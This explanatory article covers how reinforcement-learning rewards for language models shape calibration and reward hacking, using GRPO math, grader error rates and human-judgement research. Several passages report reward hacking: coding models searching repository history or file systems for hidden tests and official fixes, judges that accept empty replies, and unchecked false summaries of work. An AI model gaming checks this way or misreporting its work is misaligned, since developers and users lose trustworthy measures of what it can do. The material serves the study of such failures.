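# How the feedback in a reinforcement learning environment shapes calibration and reward hacking

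## Rewards, graders and confidence: the basic concepts

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models use it after the model has learned to predict text, to improve the model at tasks such as mathematics and programming. In a programming task, for example, the model writes a program and receives a reward if the program passes every test in a suite.

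What the model learns from this depends on the tests. If they are wrong, a useless program can earn the same reward as a correct one, and training makes both more likely. The tests may also be right about everything they check while the program slowly corrupts a customer database, with the damage appearing only a month after the reward. Part of the work may also go unchecked. If the tests run the code but none of them check the model's written summary of what it did, a false summary does not lower the reward. Each of these flaws will probably cause trouble, but it is less obvious what kind. The model might become too sure of its answers or develop a bad habit that does not show in its scores, or the flaw might only slow the learning down.

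Faulty tests are common enough to matter. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grading errors, cites an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of software repair tasks. An automated attacker found a known-incorrect patch that passed the tests on 18.4% of the sampled tasks with a single try, and on 28.5% with repeated tries. The attacker was searching for flaws in the tests, so these figures show how many tasks have an exploitable flaw, not how often a model in training would end up exploiting it.

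### The training loop

The policy is the behaviour being trained, and it assigns a probability to each possible action or answer. A language model does this one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, draws one at random according to those probabilities, and continues. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers on different tries, and training depends on this variety.

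One round of the loop goes like this:

1. The training program picks a batch of tasks.
2. The policy makes several complete attempts at each task. Each attempt is a rollout. For a mathematics problem a rollout is a worked answer; for a coding agent it can run to many steps of reading files, running commands and editing.
3. A grader scores every rollout. The grader may be an answer checker, a test suite, another model acting as judge, or a person, and papers often call it the verifier.
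4. An update changes the model's parameters so that the better-scoring rollouts become more probable and the worse-scoring ones less. The next round samples from the changed policy.

The update needs some rule for what counts as better. A common one is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It compares each rollout only with the other rollouts for the same task. If a group of G rollouts has rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

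A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The update raises the probability of rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a task and two pass, with reward 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each pass has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If seven of the eight pass, each pass has an advantage of about +0.38 and the single failure about −2.65. A rare success or failure therefore has a large effect on the update. If all eight attempts get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task in that round.

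The formula uses only rewards, so a wrong program that passes the tests in the first example gets the same +1.73 as a correct one. Gupta and Joshi observe that GRPO amplifies whatever the grader accepts. Credit is also coarse, because when the only reward comes at the end, *DeepSeekMath* gives every token in the rollout the same advantage. If a coding agent fixes the bug and also deletes a log file that no test checks, the update makes both the fix and the deletion more likely. Over many rollouts, the updates to irrelevant steps should partly cancel out, since some failing attempts will contain those steps too, but the updates to steps that tend to accompany success will not.

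Most versions of the loop also subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' probabilities, multiplied by a weight β that the designer sets. The larger β is, the closer the policy stays to the starting model and the less freely it can change to increase reward.

### Human feedback and verifiable rewards

The two main forms of reinforcement learning for language models differ in their grader. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the grader is a model that imitates people's judgements. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between alternative answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences.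 Finally, they run the loop above with the reward model as grader. People therefore affect the score only indirectly, and Lambert calls the reward signal a proxy at best, which can be over-optimized.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program. *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly documented training recipe, introduced the term. The recipe's checker compared the final number in a mathematics answer with the answer key, or checked whether a text obeyed a stated constraint. A correct result earned a reward of 10 and anything else earned 0. The dataset had roughly 30,000 prompts. RLVR has since become a standard way to train models to reason and write code, often in the same pipeline as RLHF.

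The "verifiable" in RLVR means that a program can compute the reward, not that the reward is right. A program does not get tired or respond to flattery, and Gupta and Joshi note that many researchers have assumed verifiable rewards are hard to game, but a program checks only what somebody wrote it to check. A checker that compares strings may reject "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2", and one that checks only the last line gives full marks to a right answer reached by faulty reasoning. Training with verifiable rewards also still needs a limit on how far the model drifts from its starting point. In the *Tulu 3* experiments, models that drifted further typically had lower average scores across the wider set of evaluations.

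### Training reward, true reward and reward hacking

The training reward is the score the grader gives, which the training loop raises. The true reward is the score the designer would give with full knowledge of the result, such as whether the program does its job, whether the database survives the month, or whether the summary is honest. The true reward isn't available during training and can only be estimated afterwards, by better tests or closer inspection. The psychologist Robin Hogarth drew a similar distinction for human learners, calling a learning environment "kind" when its feedback matches what matters in use and "wicked" when it doesn't.

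Reward hacking is behaviour that raises the training reward but leaves the true reward unchanged or lowers it. The standard example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Researchers trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the route but not directly for progress around the course. They assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20% higher than human players without finishing the course.

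Researchers have proposed more exact definitions, which differ in what they count as reward hacking. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a pair of rewards hackable if there are two policies that the training reward ranks one way and the true reward ranks the other way. Its example is a robot that should clean three equally important rooms. If the training reward covers only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, even though cleaning two rooms is better under the true reward. If the training reward covers the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists, so leaving something out of a reward doesn't always make it hackable. That holds while the robot has only a fixed choice of rooms to clean. Skalse and colleagues proved that when all policies are considered, including those that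 act at random, a training reward is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does or gives every policy the same value, which leaves nothing to learn.

That standard is very strict, and nearly every real environment fails it. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a definition closer to what designers worry about. It applies only when the training reward correlates with the true reward in the behaviour of some starting policy, which excludes rewards that were never sensible. Hacking has then occurred if optimization leaves the true reward lower than that policy achieved. This definition misses a case that an environment's builder would want to catch, in which a coding model's test scores keep climbing but the real quality of its programs doesn't improve. The wider definition above counts that as reward hacking.

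The problem has moved from games to ordinary software work. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave current coding models unseen problems in an environment where the answers could not leak. Nearly every model still tried to find them, most often on the hardest problems, using methods such as searching the project's history for the official fix or the file system for hidden tests. Gui argues that the models learned this habit in training environments that did leak answers. That is plausible, but testing finished models shows only that the habit persists, not where it began. The rate of cheating may also be changing quickly. In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

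### Calibration and how to measure it

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are correct. A model is overconfident if its confidence is higher than the share of its answers that are correct. Calibration is separate from accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model that always reports 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence doesn't help identify the wrong answers.

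*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) lists three ways to read a language model's confidence, which has no single measure.

- **Token probabilities.** Multiply together the probabilities the model gave to each token of its answer. Long answers come out low this way: 200 tokens at 0.99 each give about 0.13. Many researchers therefore take the geometric mean instead, which in this case is 0.99.
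- **Stated confidence.** Ask the model for a number along with its answer. Users see only the text, so this is closest to what they rely on.
- **Agreement among repeated answers.** Sample the same question many times and take the share of samples that match the combined answer, the "consistency" score in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026). It costs more computation, and a model can repeat the same mistake every time; *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) likewise cautions that consistency does not guarantee correctness.

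These measures of confidence can disagree about the same answer, and even a single measure can change with how it is taken. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested five open models on four question sets. They held each answer, its stated confidence and its correctness fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when measuring its token probability. Average token confidence was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, this change reversed whether stated or token confidence looked better calibrated. Comparisons of a model before and after reinforcement learning therefore need to use the same prompt and the same measure of confidence, or the difference may come from the change in method instead of the training.

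Given a confidence and a right-or-wrong label for each answer, the usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

ECE = sum over groups of (answers in group / all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

The Brier score skips the grouping. It is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower is better. Here are both for a model that gives ten answers at 90% confidence and ten at 60%, with six right in each group:

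| Confidence | Answers | Right | Gap | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 6 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 6 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| All | 20 | 12 | ECE 0.15 | Brier score 0.285 |

In the first row, the six right answers contribute 0.1² each and the four wrong ones 0.9² each, for a total of 3.3, or 0.33 per answer. Half the answers have a gap of 0.30 and half have none, so the ECE is 0.15. The model is overconfident only when it reports 90%.

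A model can get a perfect ECE without distinguishing the questions it is likely to get right from those it is likely to get wrong, which matters when somebody starts to optimize ECE. Suppose that, on a different set of twenty questions, a model always gets the ten easy ones right but gets only two of the ten hard ones. Reporting 60% confidence on every question gives an ECE of zero, because 60% is the overall accuracy. Reporting 100% on the easy questions and 20% on the hard ones also gives zero, but is far more useful, and the Brier score improves from 0.24 to 0.08. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a model gets the best expected score by reporting its true belief. ECE also depends on how the questions are grouped, so a careful evaluation reports both ECE and the Brier score.

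Few developers report calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public documentation of nine model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found dozens of capability and safety benchmarks but no calibration results. Their review was illustrative and may have missed isolated cases. OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 did include calibration results.

### Miscalibration and wrong habits can come apart

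A flawed environment might leave a model miscalibrated, or it might teach the model a wrong habit, such as going in circles to collect points or searching for the answer key. Either problem can occur without the other.

Training can make a model overconfident even when the feedback is sound, so overconfidence is not proof of a bad grader. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) showed this in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* by training a minimal model to predict the probability of yes-or-no events. They set the true probabilities themselves and used a proper scoring rule as the reward. Standard GRPO reached an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.239, and GRPO without the division by the standard deviation reached 0.002. Accuracy was 0.75 in both cases, counting any prediction above one half as a yes. A bias in the standard version's normalisation pushed its probabilities to the extremes without making more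 of its answers wrong.

The reverse case, a wrong habit without miscalibration, can arise in ordinary set-ups. The boat agent had such a habit but expressed no confidence in anything. A coding model might copy official fixes out of the project history and report 95% confidence that its patches work. If 95% of them do work, the model is perfectly calibrated. Its habit shows only when a user brings a bug that nobody has fixed yet.

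Measured calibration also depends on who or what decides which outputs are correct. Suppose a model writes twenty programs and reports 95% confidence in each. All twenty pass the tests, but eight of them do not do the job. If passing the tests counts as correct, the ECE is 0.05 and the model looks slightly underconfident. If the program has to do the job, accuracy is 60% and the ECE is 0.35. An evaluator who takes the labels from the grader that supplied the training reward will get the first result. If that grader is faulty, measured calibration will look more reassuring as the model gets better at satisfying it.

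## Comparing what is learned from with what matters in use

Labels from a faulty grader can make a model look well calibrated when it isn't, and people can be misled by their own track records in much the same way. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, retell Lewis Thomas's story of a physician in a New York hospital early in the twentieth century who was known for diagnosing typhoid fever in its early stages. He believed that the appearance of the tongue revealed the disease, so he felt his patients' tongues before predicting typhoid, and the predictions always came true. He did not wash his hands between patients, so he was spreading the disease himself.

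The physician's patients fell ill because he had examined them, so his record could not show whether tongues reveal typhoid. Yet his feedback was plentiful, and if he had put 100% on every diagnosis, his expected calibration error would have been zero. Hogarth used the story in 2001 to introduce wicked learning environments. More of the same records would not have helped the physician. He needed to compare the situation he learned from with the one in which his judgement had to work, and someone building a training environment can start with the same comparison.

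### Six ways the two settings can match or fail to match

Hogarth and colleagues call these situations the learning setting, where a person acquires information, and the target setting, where the person uses it to predict or choose. Textbook statistics usually treats both as random samples from one population. Hogarth and colleagues drop that assumption and look at how far the information in the two settings overlaps. Their example is a personnel manager who has seen how past applicants' test scores relate to job performance and now uses scores to choose new staff. They distinguish six cases:

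- A: The settings match exactly. Scores predict performance perfectly, and they will go on doing so.
- B: The settings match apart from random error. High scorers tend to do better, with plenty of exceptions.
- C: Part of the target setting is missing from the learning setting. The manager never hired anyone who scored below 10, so there are no performance data for low scorers.
- D: The target setting has shrunk. The local university has lowered its admission standards and the strongest candidates no longer apply, but the manager doesn't know this.
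- E: The settings overlap only partly, for a systematic reason. New staff get excellent mentors, who raise their performance, and the manager credits the test. Self-fulfilling predictions like the physician's also belong here.
- F: The settings have nothing in common. The manager judges applicants by physical appearance, which is unrelated to how well they work.

The first two are kind and the other four are wicked. Hogarth and colleagues classify environments by the cause of the mismatch, not its size, so they count a noisy environment as kind even though they accept that heavy noise can leave a person predicting worse than in some wicked environments. Random errors fall on both sides and tend to cancel as cases accumulate, so the manager in case B mainly needs more data. A systematic mismatch causes errors in the same direction every time, so a larger sample may not help at all.

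Whether an environment is kind also depends on what people use it for. Records of applicants who scored above 10 are a sound basis for choosing among such applicants, but the environment becomes wicked when the manager uses those records to decide whether the cut-off should be 10. A changing environment can still be kind if the pattern of change is visible in the learning setting, as with the seasons.

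People tend to assume a match by default. Hogarth and colleagues suggest several reasons. One is that doing otherwise is hard even for careful people, because someone who knows that observations are missing often has no good way to work out what they would have shown.

### How a useless test earns a good record

Hillel Einhorn and Hogarth had already modelled in 1978 how people can stay confident in a judgement that has little or no validity, and they summarize the mechanism in *Behavioral Decision Theory* (1981). A manager who rejects an applicant never finds out how that applicant would have done. The success of those hired depends on more than the manager's judgement, including how many applicants are competent and what the firm does for its new staff. These other factors can produce a run of good results that the manager takes as confirmation of the judgement.

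Suppose 200 people apply for 40 posts, and half of the applicants would succeed in the job. The manager chooses with a test that doesn't predict success at all. The firm then gives everyone it hires a mentor, which raises their success rate to 80%.

| | Applicants | Would succeed without a mentor | Would succeed with a mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired | 40 | 20 | 32 |
| Rejected | 160 | 80 | 128 |

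The manager sees only that 32 of the 40 people hired did well. To find out whether the test helps pick better employees, the manager would have to compare hired and rejected applicants under the same treatment. In both groups, 80% would do well with mentors and 50% without, so the test doesn't help.

Hiring more people in the same way doesn't expose the mistake. The standard error of the 80% figure falls from about 6 percentage points with 40 hires to about 0.6 with 4,000, so the manager becomes very sure of the success rate but learns nothing more about the test. A manager who reports 80% confidence in each new hire is even well calibrated for as long as the mentoring lasts. If the firm cancels the mentoring, 20 of the next 40 hires succeed, and the manager's confidence is 30 points too high.

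Other combinations can make the record look just as good. If 80% of applicants would succeed without mentoring, the manager still gets 32 successes. And if the test has a little validity, a firm with many applicants for each post can raise its success rate by hiring only the very top scorers, without improving the test. Einhorn and Hogarth report that their formal model produced unwarranted confidence under a wide range of conditions. The model can show how such confidence could arise and persist, but not how common it is.

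Einhorn and Hogarth also describe an experiment that would expose the problem. A waiter believes he can tell which customers will tip well, and he gives them better service. They do tip well, but perhaps because of the service. To find out, he could give good service to some customers he expects to tip badly and poor service to some he expects to tip well. If his judgement is right, this will cost him money, and Einhorn and Hogarth doubt that people in his position would usually choose to run this test.

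### When an intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career demonstrating errors of intuition, and Gary Klein spent much of his studying experts whose intuition works. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they set out to map their disagreements and found fewer than they expected. They agree that skilled intuition requires an environment with valid cues to what is going on and an adequate opportunity to learn those cues.

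Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could detect a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, and researchers who interviewed them identified the signs they used, including some not yet described in the medical literature. Stock traders don't meet the first condition, because if public information predicted a share's future price, the price would already reflect it. Bridge and poker do meet it despite the luck involved, because a player can learn which bets are favourable even though those bets sometimes lose. A noisy environment can be kind for the same reason.

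An environment without valid cues differs from a wicked one. The trader can learn little from past prices, while the physician saw a very strong pattern and drew the wrong lesson from it.

Neither condition refers to how sure the expert feels. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt certain he could predict how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had negligible validity, yet he remained just as sure about individual candidates. Kahneman and Klein conclude that the safe way to judge a person's likely accuracy is to look at the environment and the person's history of learning in it. They add that expertise is usually uneven. An auditor may be reliable on accounts receivable but much weaker at noticing fraud, so the two conditions need checking for each kind of task.

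### Whether feedback cures overconfidence in people

Experiments on people only partly support the idea that misleading feedback is the main cause of overconfidence. If it were, accurate feedback should greatly reduce overconfidence.

Fischhoff and Slovic (1978), in *A Little Learning*, ran eight experiments in which people studied examples and then classified new ones, giving a probability that each answer was right. In the first, participants spent five minutes with ten handwriting samples, five by Americans and five by Europeans. Half the group saw the correct labels and half did not. Fischhoff and Slovic expected the labels to breed false confidence on tasks too hard to learn. Their results for five of the tasks, with all figures in per cent, were:

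| Task | Right, with labels | Confidence, with labels | Right, no labels | Confidence, no labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting | 77.0 | 74.5 | 53.3 | 64.5 |
| Ulcer diagnosis | 76.3 | 70.2 | 58.5 | 59.9 |
| Stock prices | 49.3 | 64.3 | 44.0 | 67.1 |
| Horse races | 41.5 | 60.3 | 39.1 | 65.1 |
| Children's drawings | 54.1 | 66.7 | 52.3 | 67.7 |

The first two tasks turned out to be learnable, to the experimenters' surprise, and people who saw labels became more accurate and reasonably calibrated on them. On the other three, labels barely improved accuracy and did not increase confidence. Both groups were overconfident from the start. Confidence without labels was about 65% on almost every task, including the horse races, where a random choice among three horses would be right a third of the time. When the experimenters warned another group that the children's drawings might be impossible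 to tell apart, average confidence fell by only about five points. Only 6 of the 76 people in that group accepted the offer to answer 50% throughout. Fischhoff and Slovic concluded that merely understanding what a task asks for can make people feel competent at it.

But labelled examples are not feedback on a person's own judgements, which Sieck and Arkes (2005) tested directly in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*. Their participants used five facts about a prospective juror, such as age and religious attendance, to predict whether the juror favoured letting terminally ill patients end their lives. Some could also consult a statistical equation that had correctly predicted 77% of earlier cases.

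In the first experiment, 114 students made 120 predictions, some learning the right answer after each, and then all made 60 more without feedback. Among those without the equation, overconfidence on the final 60 was 0.13 with feedback and 0.15 without, a difference that chance could easily explain. In the second experiment, with 148 paid participants, some also saw graphs comparing their average confidence with their share of right answers, but this had no detectable effect. In the third, with 75 students, the feedback group had to answer questions from memory about how overconfident they had been and how far they should adjust. Overconfidence fell from 0.10 to 0.06.

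The gap closed because the feedback group consulted the equation more often and its accuracy rose from 0.64 to 0.68. Average confidence was 0.74 in both groups. In a separate check without the equation, the same exercise did lower confidence, from about 0.75 to 0.71. So people can act on feedback about their calibration, but they needed a lot of prompting.

Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, compared feedback about a person's judgements with information about the subject matter. They showed 84 students 100 slides of artworks and asked for the probability that each work came from the later of two periods. One group then got performance feedback, a graph of their own calibration and a few minutes of advice. A second group got a half-hour lecture on art history, which Stone and Opel call environmental feedback. A control group did an unrelated task.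 Everyone then judged 100 new slides.

Performance feedback left accuracy on the hard slides almost unchanged but reduced overconfidence from 0.188 to 0.106, compared with a drop from 0.188 to 0.168 in the control group. The lecture taught the students a lot about art, raising their accuracy on the hard slides from 57% to 71%. But their overconfidence stayed at about 0.18, so their average confidence must have risen about as much as their accuracy, from roughly 75% to 90%. On the easy slides, the lecture raised overconfidence from 0.041 to 0.112.

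Some cases are more encouraging. Sieck and Arkes cite a study in which expert bridge players were extremely good at judging their chances of making a contract, perhaps because the game gives regular feedback on a well-defined task. Hogarth and colleagues report that people who experienced a simulated random process many times gave quite accurate answers to probability problems that people usually get wrong. But calibration gains may be narrow. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) note that the improvement from one training programme did not carry over to tasks with the same response format but different content.

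Most participants in the three main sets of experiments were overconfident, even though none of the experiments gave them misleading feedback. So a person's overconfidence is weak evidence that they learned in a wicked environment. Hogarth and colleagues describe a kind environment as a necessary condition for accurate intuition, and these results suggest that it is often not sufficient for calibration.

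### The six cases in a training environment

In reinforcement learning, the learning setting consists of the training tasks, the tools and files available to the model, and the grader. The target setting is the work the model will do after training, judged by the true reward. Hogarth and colleagues wrote about people and mention machine learning only for its techniques for testing results on fresh samples, so the following examples are extrapolated from their cases.

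| Case | Example in training | Likely result in use |
|---|---|---|
| A: exact match | A board game where the reward is winning under the official rules | The skill transfers |
| B: random error | Tests that sometimes time out because the machine is busy | Slower learning in the right direction |
| C: missing data | Tests check the code and nobody checks the model's summary of its work | Nothing has trained the summaries to be true |
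| D: narrower target | Easy and hard tasks in training, only hard ones from users | Lower success than in training |
| E: partial overlap | A project history that contains the official fix | Success falls when the help is gone |
| F: no overlap | A judge that rewards length when users need correct answers | Longer answers that are no more correct |

Case D can produce overconfidence even when every grade is correct. Suppose a model solves 95% of easy tasks and 45% of hard ones, trains on equal numbers of each, and cannot tell them apart. If it reports 70% confidence on every task, it is calibrated in training. If users solve the easy tasks themselves and bring only the hard ones, the model is overconfident by 25 percentage points.

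Case E takes two forms that call for different checks. In the first, the learner gets outside help that exists only in the learning setting, as with the leaked fix and the mentors, so the builder should check what the environment supplies. In the second, the agent changes the outcome, as the physician did, so the builder should check what the policy can alter. For example, an agent rewarded for predicting whether a server will fail can make its predictions come true if it has permission to run commands on that server. A real environment will often have several of these mismatches at once, along with random noise.

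### Where the analogy holds and where it breaks

The classification applies fairly well to reinforcement learning because it concerns only the relation between the setting where learning happens and the setting where what is learned gets used. The predictions about what the learner will do apply less well, because a person draws inferences from a sample of experience, while training pushes a policy towards whatever earned reward.

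If somebody tells the manager about the mentors, the manager can discount the record and stop trusting the test. A reinforcement learning update has no such step, so it makes a wrongly accepted rollout more probable whether or not the model could have recognized the mistake. The ability to spot faulty tests may only help the model pass them.

A high success rate is also less misleading for a policy than for a person. Einhorn and Hogarth's manager gains confidence in a worthless test because most hires do well. Suppose a policy sometimes consults an equally worthless test before acting and succeeds 80% of the time either way. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so consulting the test has an expected advantage of zero, and the high success rate does not reinforce the habit. But if every rollout consults the test, there is no comparison to make and so no pressure to drop it. And if the policy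 tends to consult the test in the same rollouts where it does something useful, GRPO reinforces both.

The manager also never learns how rejected applicants would have performed, whereas a grader normally scores every rollout, including the bad ones. Outcomes can still be missing in training when the policy's choices determine what gets graded, for instance if an agent may decline tasks and nobody checks whether it could have done them.

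Rare errors are much more dangerous when training a policy than when estimating a success rate. If one in a hundred of the manager's records is wrong, the estimate is off by at most a percentage point. But a policy generates the records it learns from, so training can make an error more common. Suppose one rollout in a group of eight happens to produce a wrong answer that the grader accepts, while the seven honest attempts fail. As the group's only success, that rollout gets a large advantage, which makes similar rollouts more likely in the next round. An error is therefore harmless noise only if it is random with respect to everything the policy can vary. For example, timeouts on a busy machine stop being random once the policy can affect how busy the machine is.

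The human findings on overconfidence transfer least well to models. People seem to bring much of their overconfidence to the task, and they often ignore correction. A policy can become overconfident for a simpler reason, even when every reward is correct. Suppose yes is the right answer to 60% of yes-or-no questions, and nothing in a question indicates which answer is right. If the model answers yes with probability p, its expected reward is 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p), or 0.4 + 0.2p, which is highest when p is 1. Training on correctness therefore pushes the probability of yes towards 100%, although yes is right only 60% of the time. A penalty for drifting from the starting model will limit this but not reverse it. The confidence a model states in words may not change in the same way, because a grader that scores only the answer doesn't directly reward or penalize it.

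There is no reason to expect a policy to resist correction as much as the participants in Sieck and Arkes's first two experiments did. A training update does not depend on anyone paying attention to the feedback, and Bereket and Leskovec's small model became almost perfectly calibrated once they changed the update rule. Stone and Opel's distinction between knowing more and knowing how much one knows is still a useful warning, because a reward for correct answers contains no term for confidence.

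Kahneman and Klein's conditions have fairly direct counterparts in reinforcement learning. The prompt and tools must contain enough information to find the right answer. Some attempts at each training task must succeed and others fail, because a group of attempts with identical rewards produces no update. The grader must also stay accurate as training pushes the policy toward whatever the grader accepts, a condition Kahneman and Klein had no reason to include for nurses and firefighters.

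A builder who suspects that leaked fixes explain a model's success can run an experiment like the waiter's by testing the trained model on the same tasks with the project history removed. If its success rate drops from 80% to 50%, the history accounted for 30 percentage points. The waiter had to risk his tips, but the builder needs only a copy of the model and some computing time.

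## Predicting what a grader's mistakes will teach

Testing a model without the project history shows how much it relied on leaked fixes, but only after training. A builder who suspects that a grader makes mistakes will want to predict their effect before training starts. The grader's error rate predicts the effect of some mistakes fairly well, but it can be badly misleading about mistakes that a model can learn to trigger.

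### Measuring the error rates

A grader that returns only pass or fail can accept a wrong result (a false positive) or reject a right one (a false negative). The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong results that the grader accepts, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of right results that it rejects.

To estimate both, a builder samples rollouts from the policy, finds out by some better method which ones are right, and compares the findings with the grader's verdicts. Suppose the builder does this for 500 rollouts:

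| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Wrong | 30 | 270 | 300 |

The FPR is 30/300, or 10%, and the FNR is 20/200, also 10%. Checking only the 210 accepted rollouts would instead give an error rate of 14%, because 30 of them are wrong. That rate depends on the policy as well as the grader. If the policy were right only a tenth of the time, half of the rollouts the same grader accepted would be wrong.

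The share of accepted results that are wrong still helps identify tasks with bad tests. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) measured it before training by drawing 16 programs per task from the model and running each against both the original tests and a much larger set. This takes little computation and no human labels, but it gives little information about hard tasks. If only four of the 16 programs pass the original tests, and all four also pass the larger set, the true share of wrong programs among those accepted could still be as high as 60%.

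For mathematics, a builder can test the checker without any model. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote nearly 5,000 correct answers in ways that could not change their value, so every rejection was a false negative. Four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers, and two configurations of the same software library disagreed on half of them. In the library's default configuration, whitespace and punctuation, such as a full stop after the answer, caused 93% of the failures.

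Xin also changed the value of answers to look for false positives. One checker allowed a relative error of one in 10,000, so it accepted every answer that was off by one when the correct answer was 10,000 or more, and none when it was smaller. The average false positive rate over the whole test was 16%, which doesn't show that the errors depended on the size of the answer. Models will not produce these altered answers as often as the test did, so the method is better at finding faults than at estimating error rates in training.

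### Which graders accept too much and which reject too much

Rule-based answer checkers err mostly by rejecting correct answers. In the studies that Gupta and Joshi survey, at least 99% of the mathematics answers these checkers accept are correct, but the checkers accept only 86% to 93% of correct answers. On general science questions, they accept only 35% to 58% of correct answers.

Language model judges more often accept wrong answers. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, one study found that a rule-based checker had an FNR of 10.4% and no false positives, while a language model judge had an FNR of 16.2% and an FPR of 33.6%. Some judges can even accept a reply that consists only of a colon or a stock opening for a piece of reasoning. The average FPR on such replies was 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 6.0% for OpenAI's o1, both older models.

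Test suites for code usually err by accepting incorrect programs, because they cover only some of the possible inputs. These tendencies all have exceptions. One reward model for mathematics accepted 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of right ones. When a language model wrote new tests to repair weak suites, 61.9% of its tests were defective and rejected the official solution. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of the error depends more on what a grader checks and who built it than on whether it is a rule, a test suite or a model.

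### What random errors do to the learning signal

An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the rollout is correct. When errors are random, the two error rates are enough to predict the direction of learning.

Let c be the share of rollouts that are right. A right rollout earns an average reward of 1 − FNR, and a wrong one earns FPR. The difference between them is

J = 1 − FPR − FNR

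and the average reward over all rollouts is FPR + cJ. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each reward, which leaves:

- For a right rollout: (1 − FNR) − (FPR + cJ) = J(1 − c)
- For a wrong rollout: FPR − (FPR + cJ) = −cJ

With a perfect grader, J is 1 and these become 1 − c and −c. Random errors therefore multiply the learning signal by J. If J is positive, training still favours right answers, but more weakly. If J is zero, right and wrong answers receive the same reward on average, so there is nothing to learn. If J is negative, wrong answers get more reward and training makes them more common. On the MATH-500 figures above, J is about 0.90 for the rule-based checker and 0.50 for the judge.

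This is an average, and a single group can differ from it quite a bit. Suppose two of eight rollouts are right, and the grader accepts those two and one wrong answer. The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so the three accepted rollouts each get an advantage of about +1.29 and the other five get about −0.77. Without the mistake, the right answers would have got +1.73 and the wrong one −0.58. The mistake therefore causes the update to make the wrong answer more likely and to reinforce the right answers less. If the error was random, the grader will reject most similar answers in later groups, and those updates will reverse the effect. If the grader accepts that kind of answer every time, each group that contains one will reinforce it again.

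Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how these pushes add up over a whole training run. In their simplest model, the share p of wrong answers to a task changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. For any positive J, p keeps falling towards zero, unless the model always fails at the task. A noisy grader therefore slows learning without changing where it ends, and Rad and colleagues estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps. The rule is approximate because errors also change σ.

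To test the prediction, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to write Python programs. They treated a test suite's verdicts as correct and flipped some of them at random, with five runs for each setting. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems.

| FPR | FNR | J | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
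| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The direction of learning changed at J = 0, as predicted. All the noisy runs were still behind when training stopped after 1,410 steps, so the experiment does not show that they eventually catch up. A penalty for drifting from the starting model can make the gap permanent, because the policy settles where the push from the reward balances the penalty, and a smaller J means a weaker push.

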